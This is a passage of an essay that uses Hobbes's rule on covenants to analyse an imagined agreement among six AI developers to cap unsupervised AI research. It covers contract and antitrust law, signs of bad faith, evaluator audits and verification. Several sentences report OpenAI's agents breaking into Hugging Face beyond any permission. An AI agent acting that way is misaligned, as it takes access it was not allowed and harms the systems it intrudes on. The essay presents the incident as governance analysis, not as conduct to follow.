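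This difference matters less than it might seem for a rival deciding whether to go first. Ann does not care whether Ben delivers the barrel because he promised it to her or because he fears a fine, so knowing that the state will make him deliver should raise her confidence. However, SB 53 does not require anyone to slow down, so it gives a rival confidence about audits and incident reports but hardly any about pace.

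The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these duties are set by law, a company cannot remove them by editing its framework. The duties apply to American and Chinese developers as well as to Mistral, but only if the developer puts its models on the European market. A developer that uses its most dangerous model only inside its own laboratories in Shanghai or San Francisco may therefore face little risk of penalties under the Act.

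American courts generally do not enforce a promise unless the promiser received something for it, which is close to Hobbes's rule about bare promises. They make an exception, called promissory estoppel, when the promiser should have expected someone to rely on the promise, the person did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The researcher who turned down a better job might try this argument. A court could well find that a policy subject to revision was not a definite enough promise, or award her some money without ordering the company to keep its safeguard.

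Contract law treats exchanged promises as binding more readily than Hobbes does. If two companies agree to perform, one in March and the other in June, the agreement binds both from the day they make it, and a court can award damages to either if the other breaks it. In principle, developers could therefore leave the state of nature by signing a contract, but the Accord's signatories did not do so. Courts also consider whether the parties meant to be legally bound, and the Accord's most powerful signatory describes it as "morally binding", which suggests that the signatories did not expect to defend it in court.

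Federal law adds little that the companies can rely on. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading developers in August 2026 to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller companies. A rule that a company's rivals cannot read does little to assure them, even if the government enforces it. In June, OpenAI had asked for a public federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In Hobbes's terms, OpenAI was asking for a sovereign and proposing what that sovereign should command.

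### Agreements between rivals and competition law

A contract to slow down might also violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the leading developers to delay better products could look like a cartel's promise to restrict output. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

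A good motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they were limiting a specific hazard, as industries often do through technical standards, many of which courts allow. The outcome would depend on the details, and few companies would want to be the test case.

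Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. He and Amodei can both be right, because they may have different acts in mind. A company breaks no competition law by deciding on its own to hire evaluators or delay a model, but it risks doing so if it agrees with a rival that both will delay.

The legally safest way for developers to restrain themselves is therefore to announce a unilateral policy, which on Hobbes's principles is a bare promise and does not bind them. A definite exchange of promises about pace would bind them, but a court might refuse to enforce it or even punish them for it. Hobbes held that a covenant binds only if the thing promised is lawful, and he suspected private leagues between subjects of the same state of having an unlawful purpose, since the state already protects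 its subjects. That reason for suspicion is much weaker when the state has told its subjects to police themselves.

Legislation could remove the difficulty by exempting safety agreements from competition law or by imposing the limits directly, but it would not reach every developer. The president announced the Accord with the six American companies but rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, three leading Chinese developers, made no promise in the Accord, and no American law could give a rival much confidence about how fast they will train models in China.

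### Whether companies under law are in a state of nature

A critic could object that Hobbes's rules do not apply here, because he wrote about people with no government over them and AI developers are subject to several. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in the same city. They pay taxes, sign leases and sue people, and the police would intervene if one robbed the other. On this view, a developer has no more right than any other subject to treat its promises as void because it has become suspicious of a competitor.

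But for Hobbes, two parties can be in a state of nature toward each other even when each lives under laws. Kings are in this position, although each has courts at home. Locke's Swiss would have been under a government in Switzerland. A covenant is exempt from the rule about suspicion only when there is a common power over both parties. So we have to consider each promise separately, because two companies can be in civil society for one promise and close to a state of nature for another. OpenAI's promise to pay its landlord is under a common power, and so, more or less, is its promise to follow its current safety framework. If OpenAI promised Google that it would train its next model more slowly, that promise would be under a common power only if a court would enforce it.

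The objection is still partly right. Hobbes excused the party due to perform first because he might be betraying his life to an enemy. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI did not, Anthropic might lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops, but the law would still protect its employees from attack. The argument from self-defence therefore has little force between American developers. That leaves the weaker argument about losing one's reason for promising, which excuses a developer only if its doubts are serious enough given the stakes.

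A developer might answer that it risks far more than money, because a reckless rival with a lead could build something that kills people. That may be true, but slowing down does not by itself expose the developer to this danger as pulling down a fort exposes a prince. The rival's model is dangerous whether or not the developer keeps racing, and racing may make it more dangerous. The developer would have to show that its own speed protects people, perhaps because it could build defences in time or because rivals would copy its safeguards. Amodei makes both claims. If they are correct, going first risks more than lost profit, and a developer needs a stronger reason to do it. Otherwise, a developer that keeps its word mainly risks losing market share.

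## Reasonable suspicion between rival AI developers

AI developers have not publicly exchanged definite promises to limit what they do, so applying Hobbes's rule to them requires an imagined covenant. Suppose that on 29 September 2026, the day they signed the White House Accord, the same six companies also made one another a more definite promise. From 1 January 2027, each would cap the computing power it lets AI agents use for AI research without human direction. Suppose too that the law permits this agreement but no court will enforce it. Until January, no company has performed its part, so the agreement is a covenant of mutual trust, and a reasonable suspicion can void it.

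Under the new-cause rule, a signatory can cite only what happened or came to light after 29 September, and only if it is a sign that a rival will not perform. How strong the sign must be depends on the stakes and on how much the company trusted its rival to begin with. For now, we consider one rival at a time and assume a confidence of 0.95 at signing and a threshold of 0.8. As the earlier calculation for Ann showed, a sign then releases the company only if it is more than 4.75 times as likely from a rival that will default as from one that will perform. The likelihoods below are rough guesses, but they help compare different kinds of evidence.

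### Commercial pressure

All six companies knew when they signed that their rivals had reasons to cheat. In *Pacing the Frontier* that July, more than a thousand AI employees had described the pressure not to slow down. Two weeks before the signing, ABC News listed competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to any slowdown, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. A company that withdrew in November because its rivals had investors to please would, like Ann lying awake over the miller, be acting on a reason for suspicion it already had when it signed.

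A change in the pressure on a rival could count as a new fact. In September OpenAI said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. If it reversed that decision in November, its rivals would learn only a little about whether it would keep the cap, since a company that means to keep it may also want to raise money. If the reversal were 1.2 times as likely from a company that would break the cap as from one that would keep it, confidence that OpenAI would keep it would fall from 0.95 to 0.94. Hobbes might not count the reversal as a sign of the will, because being tempted is different from giving in. The experiments on second movers suggest that this is too strict. People cheated more when cheating paid more, so a larger temptation is some evidence of what a rival will do.

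### When a rival weakens its own policy

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

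Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it published the new version. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

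The six companies signed their imagined covenant seven months after the revision, so none of them could cite the revision afterwards. But how much would it have counted if Anthropic had made it in October?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic objected to pausing mainly because others might not pause, and a covenant answers this objection because the others have promised to accept the same cap. Anthropic also still promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. When a company abandons a one-sided promise because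 nobody reciprocated, that is little evidence of how it would treat a reciprocal one. It would have been a much worse sign if Anthropic had justified the change by saying it no longer thought the activity was dangerous.

However, if Anthropic had promised a rival that it would pause, most of its reasons would not have released it from that promise. Hobbes did not excuse people because of a danger that they foresaw when they promised and that has not come any closer. By its own account, Anthropic recognised in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be beyond any company acting alone. It also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" about the danger that a careful developer would pause while reckless ones raced ahead. The ambiguity of the tests and the turn in politics are more plausibly new, but neither is a sign of what a rival intends.

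Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on their rivals. Google DeepMind reasoned in its February 2025 framework that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant developers took similar ones. OpenAI added its own clause about less careful rivals that April. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying it would address this through its usage rules and misuse investigations. These changes were public long before September 2026, and they do little to distinguish trustworthy signatories from the rest, since three of the six had loosened their policies or made them conditional.

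The timing of a change can be more informative than its content. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied that level. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that the relevant threats came mostly from large numbers of outside users. That may well be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had a reason to narrow it. Suppose that in December a signatory redefined "without human direction" so that most of its automated research fell outside the cap. If a company that meant to default were five times as likely to do this as one that meant to perform, its rivals' confidence in it would fall to 0.79, and they could withdraw.

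### Late reports and failures of control

Developers have often published safety documents late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of its tests and limits, about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revision within three months and took about six. These delays are too old to void a covenant made in September 2026, but they help show what a new delay would mean.

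Suppose the signatories also agreed to publish by 1 December how much computing power their agents were already using. Publishing a week late is only weak evidence that a company will default, because companies that intend to comply are busy too. If lateness is 1.5 times as likely from a defaulter, confidence that the company will comply falls only to 0.93. Still refusing to publish after several reminders is much stronger evidence. If refusal is six times as likely from a defaulter, confidence falls to 0.76. Lateness is less informative when a company is always late, so a poor record partly protects the company from suspicion.

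Failures of control raise a harder problem because they show what a company is able to do, whereas Hobbes asked about its will. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this. Still, a developer that agrees to cap what its agents do but cannot control them might exceed the cap without deciding to, much as Ben might fail to deliver a barrel that had burned. On a strict reading, Hobbes's rule keeps the rivals in the covenant and entitles them only to OpenAI's honest effort. But a rival that cares about its threshold has no reason to distinguish between a partner that will not perform and one that cannot.

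The distinction is less sharp if the company had warning. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Ignoring a warning is a choice, so it is closer to a sign of the will than the break-in is. A chief executive who first read the story after signing has a fair claim to treat it as new, but one who read it beforehand cannot rely on it.

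Admitting a failure can also count in a company's favour. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. A rival who reads this should trust Anthropic's control of its systems somewhat less. But a company that planned to hide its breaches would have had good reason not to disclose the gap, so the rival should probably trust Anthropic's candour a little more.

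### Evidence that a company withholds

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised them.

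Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

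METR published this on 5 November, so it would be new to the signatories. But redaction by itself is weak evidence of bad faith, because any developer protects its trade secrets, whatever it plans to do in January. If a developer that defaults is 1.1 times as likely to redact this much as one that keeps the covenant, confidence in Anthropic stays at about 0.95. Anthropic's stated reason also fits the purpose of the covenant, since publishing a faster way to train models would help everyone race. The reason is convenient too, because Anthropic is withholding the evidence from the rivals who most want to check it.

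A companion document has more bearing on whether Anthropic can be trusted to report on itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a less confident private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed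 the company's early warning threshold.

The understatement dates from August, but rivals learned of it in November, so it passes the test of newness, as a late discovery about Ben and the miller would. It is a modest sign of the will. Anthropic's estimate was close to a number that mattered, and Anthropic told the public which side of the number it was on without saying how unsure it was. A company that did this with a cap on computing power might report that it was under the limit when it did not know. On the other hand, Anthropic had given METR the private version, and it let METR publish the comparison even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Few companies that planned to deceive their rivals would do that. If we assume that a defaulter is twice as likely as a company that keeps the covenant to make such an understatement, confidence falls to about 0.90, and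 the covenant stands.

### A sudden gain in capability

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which concerns a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had already argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence.

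This news would alarm the other five signatories, and it is new, but it is not a sign that Anthropic will exceed the cap in January. A company can find faster methods in November and still keep its promise. The news does raise the stakes, because a rival that is pulling ahead can do more damage by defaulting. Ann was in this position when her spare bucket split.

If a signatory's models made the same gain in March, and nobody could explain the rate of improvement without a great deal of unsupervised AI research, its rivals would have evidence that it had already broken the covenant. They would have to interpret it carefully, because hiring, better data or a clever idea can also cause a sudden improvement. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

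A leading company may also respond to its lead with restraint. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company was therefore still willing to hold models back after the February revision, contrary to what some readers had inferred from it.

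It is less clear how much this should reassure the other signatories. The pause probably costs Anthropic money, which makes it better evidence than an essay. But the imagined covenant limits research, and a pause in general release leaves a company free to use its new models internally. Brinsa points out that a model can help build its successor inside the laboratory while the public still sees the previous generation. If a company that will keep the cap is 1.5 times as likely to pause as one that won't, the pause raises confidence that the company will keep it from 0.95 to about 0.97. A pause in internal use would be much stronger evidence.

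### The record of earlier commitments

In 2023, leading AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. The best study of whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those eight.

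OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The lowest score was 13 per cent and the average was 52 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need to copy them.

These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't say how would score badly, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. A company could also earn credit for describing a procedure that its staff ignored. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and much of their wording was vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. A high score also doesn't guarantee much about a company's control over its agents. The company with the highest score owned the agents that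 broke into Hugging Face less than a year after the study appeared.

The 52 per cent figure therefore does not measure the chance that a typical developer will keep a new promise. The imagined covenant has one measurable term, and each company would make it to rivals who are watching, whereas the 2023 commitments were broader, and the companies made them to a government that did not check. The record is a reason for caution about the 16 companies, but it does not supply a value for *p*. It gives no reason for caution about xAI, which was not among them.

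Suppose that Google signed in September 2026 and withdrew in December, citing this study, which had been public for a year. On Hobbes's rule, Google would have no excuse, because the record had not stopped it from promising. The rule makes sense here because every developer has some broken or half-kept promise in its past. If an old record were enough, any signatory could leave at any time, and the covenant would bind only those who still wanted to be in it. Google could also have used the record before it signed, as a reason to refuse or to demand inspections. By signing without inspections, it let the other five plan on its performance.

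A rival's past record still matters indirectly, because it affects how much a company trusts that rival at the start. A signatory that thought poorly of a rival's record and was barely confident enough to sign could leave over almost any new sign of bad faith. If researchers showed in November that a signatory had falsified its test results in 2024, its rivals could treat the finding as new evidence, even though the conduct was old.

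### Six parties and one defection

So far each company has judged its rivals one at a time, but in the imagined covenant each has five partners, and its own restraint may be worthwhile only if all five perform. Suppose one defection ruins the agreement, because the defector pulls ahead and the others have to follow. Suppose also that what one company does reveals nothing about what the rest will do. If a signatory believes each of the others will perform with probability *p*, it should put the chance that all five perform at *p*⁵.

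At *p* = 0.97 this is about 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the signatory should perform. At *p* = 0.95 it is about 0.77, so the signatory should not perform, even though it trusts each partner well above the threshold. To reach 0.8 overall, it would need to trust each partner at about 0.956. The agreement can therefore fail without any company being suspicious of a particular partner.

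A company that signed at 0.95 would also find it hard to justify leaving. The multiplication gave the same result in September as in December, so it is not a new cause. Hobbes would hold the company to its promise, or tell it that it should have done the calculation before signing.

An agreement among six companies is also easier to upset than one between two. Suppose a company is 97% confident that each of its five partners will comply. If a bad sign appears about one partner, the chance that all five will comply falls below 0.8 once confidence in that partner drops below about 0.90. This takes a sign roughly 3.5 times as likely to come from a company that will default as from one that will comply. With only one partner, the sign would have to be about eight times as likely. A sign that bears on all five at once, such as a new government policy that rewards speed, needs to be only about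 1.5 times as likely. Once one company withdraws, the others have a new cause of fear, whether or not its suspicion was sound.

AI developers do not decide independently, since they share investors, suppliers and a fear of Chinese competitors. If each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, the chance that all five perform is 95 per cent if they would all default on the same occasions, and 75 per cent if no two ever would. Shared pressures therefore make the agreement safer than it would be if the developers decided independently, provided that those pressures do not also make each company more likely to default.

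Dropping the assumption that one defection is fatal makes a larger difference. The table gives the chance that enough partners perform, assuming independence again.

| Confidence in each partner | All five perform | At least four perform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

If the agreement can survive one defector, a company could join with partners whom it trusts at only 0.85. The negotiators might set the cap high enough that a single cheat would gain little before the others noticed. A higher cap would be less ambitious, but a stricter one would be useless if it collapsed in its first month. The agreement might also survive a breach by the slowest of the six companies but not one by the fastest.

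### Evaluators, audits and disclosure

Submitting to an arbiter requires another covenant of mutual trust. An outside evaluator such as METR avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to promise to obey it. Each company still judges for itself whether its fear is reasonable, but the evaluations give both the company and the people judging it better evidence.

Suppose that a signatory is 90 per cent confident in each of its five partners, which gives only a 59 per cent chance that all five perform. Once the cap is in force, evaluators inspect all five. They catch 80 per cent of companies that are breaking the cap and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of those that are keeping it. A company that complies is therefore 4.75 times as likely to get a clean report as one that does not, and a clean report raises the signatory's confidence in a partner to about 98 per cent. If all five get clean reports,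 the chance that all five are complying is about 89 per cent, well above the threshold.

One drawback is that even if all five companies keep the cap, there is a 23 per cent chance that the evaluators will wrongly accuse at least one of them. An accusation would lower confidence in that company from 0.90 to 0.36, so the companies would need a second inspection before anyone acted on the first. An inspection also reveals only what a company has already done, which is indirect evidence of what it will do months later.

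The value of a clean report also depends on the evaluator's terms. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, the absence of bad ones proves little. METR had better terms for its November assessment. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Even so, METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

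A covenant among six companies also requires evaluators to treat all of them alike. The nearest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. If only one company opens its files, as Anthropic did in the autumn, its rivals learn a good deal about its faults while keeping their own private, and it may then attract more suspicion than they do.

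*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk has proposed that American and leading Chinese developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find problems and a strong incentive to look for them, but they also have a motive to report problems that don't exist. An evaluator with no stake in the result would be more believable.

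Companies can also disclose more voluntarily. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and its second came out within six months of its first. The company also sets public goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months before its target date. This is mild evidence of reliability, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

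Anthropic's promise of outside review shows how much can depend on a company's own judgment. The company must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic decided that its expected progress met this threshold but that its newest released model did not. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the review was required.

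Introducing the limit in stages would reduce the need for trust. If the six companies tightened the cap in ten equal steps, with an inspection after each, the threshold for the first step would fall from 0.8 to about 0.29, as it did in Ann's grain trade. A company that put the chance of full compliance at 0.59 could then reasonably begin. As before, this assumes that any company that honours the first step will honour the rest, and that no company could win a decisive lead within a single step.

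### Verifying and compelling

None of these measures forces anyone to keep an agreement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include mandatory correction of failures and channels for reporting them outside the company. An evaluator who finds that a company has exceeded the cap can tell its rivals, who can then stop complying too. That threat may be enough to make a company comply if it prefers a common limit to a race, but it won't deter a company that would rather race whatever the others do.

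Some proposals would compel companies to submit to verification without compelling them to keep to a limit. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to find out what METR could not publish. A subpoena forces a company to hand over evidence, but if the evidence showed that the company had broken a promise to its rivals, the company would be no more obliged to keep the promise than before.

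Compulsory verification could still do much of what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. It would prevent a company from shutting out inspectors just when it had something to hide, and a refusal to comply would be a clear new sign that the company did not intend to keep the agreement. It would not compensate a company that performed first and was cheated.

### Suspicion as a pretext

A sceptic can argue that developers will use this scheme to excuse what they want to do anyway. Each company judges its own fear, has a commercial interest in finding that fear reasonable, and can always find something to be afraid of. If all five partners are honest, but each has a 10 per cent chance per quarter of doing something that looks bad, such as publishing late or rewriting a policy, the chance of at least one such sign is 41 per cent in a quarter and 88 per cent in a year, so a company looking for a way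 out will usually find one within a year.

The new-cause rule gives some protection, because the company must name a specific, dated fact to justify its fear. Outsiders can check whether that fact is older than the promise and whether companies that keep their word often behave the same way, even though they cannot see whether the fear is sincere. They can also check what the company did before it withdrew. If it reserved computing power for unsupervised research in October and withdrew over a rumour in November, the rumour was probably not the reason.

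A company's choice of remedy also helps show whether its suspicion is sincere. A company that is sincerely worried about a rival should want to know whether it is right, so it should be willing to state its grounds, ask for an inspection and suspend its performance only until the answer comes, as Pufendorf recommended. A company that wants to escape the agreement has reason to avoid these steps, since the inspection might clear its rival. This test will sometimes be unfair, because an honest company may not be able to wait for an inspector if a rival could gain a decisive lead in a few weeks. The six companies could guard against this by agreeing in advance how quickly inspectors must report and what each company may do in the meantime. Any of them could break that agreement too, but the others would then learn more about its intentions than they could have from a late report or a redacted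 page.
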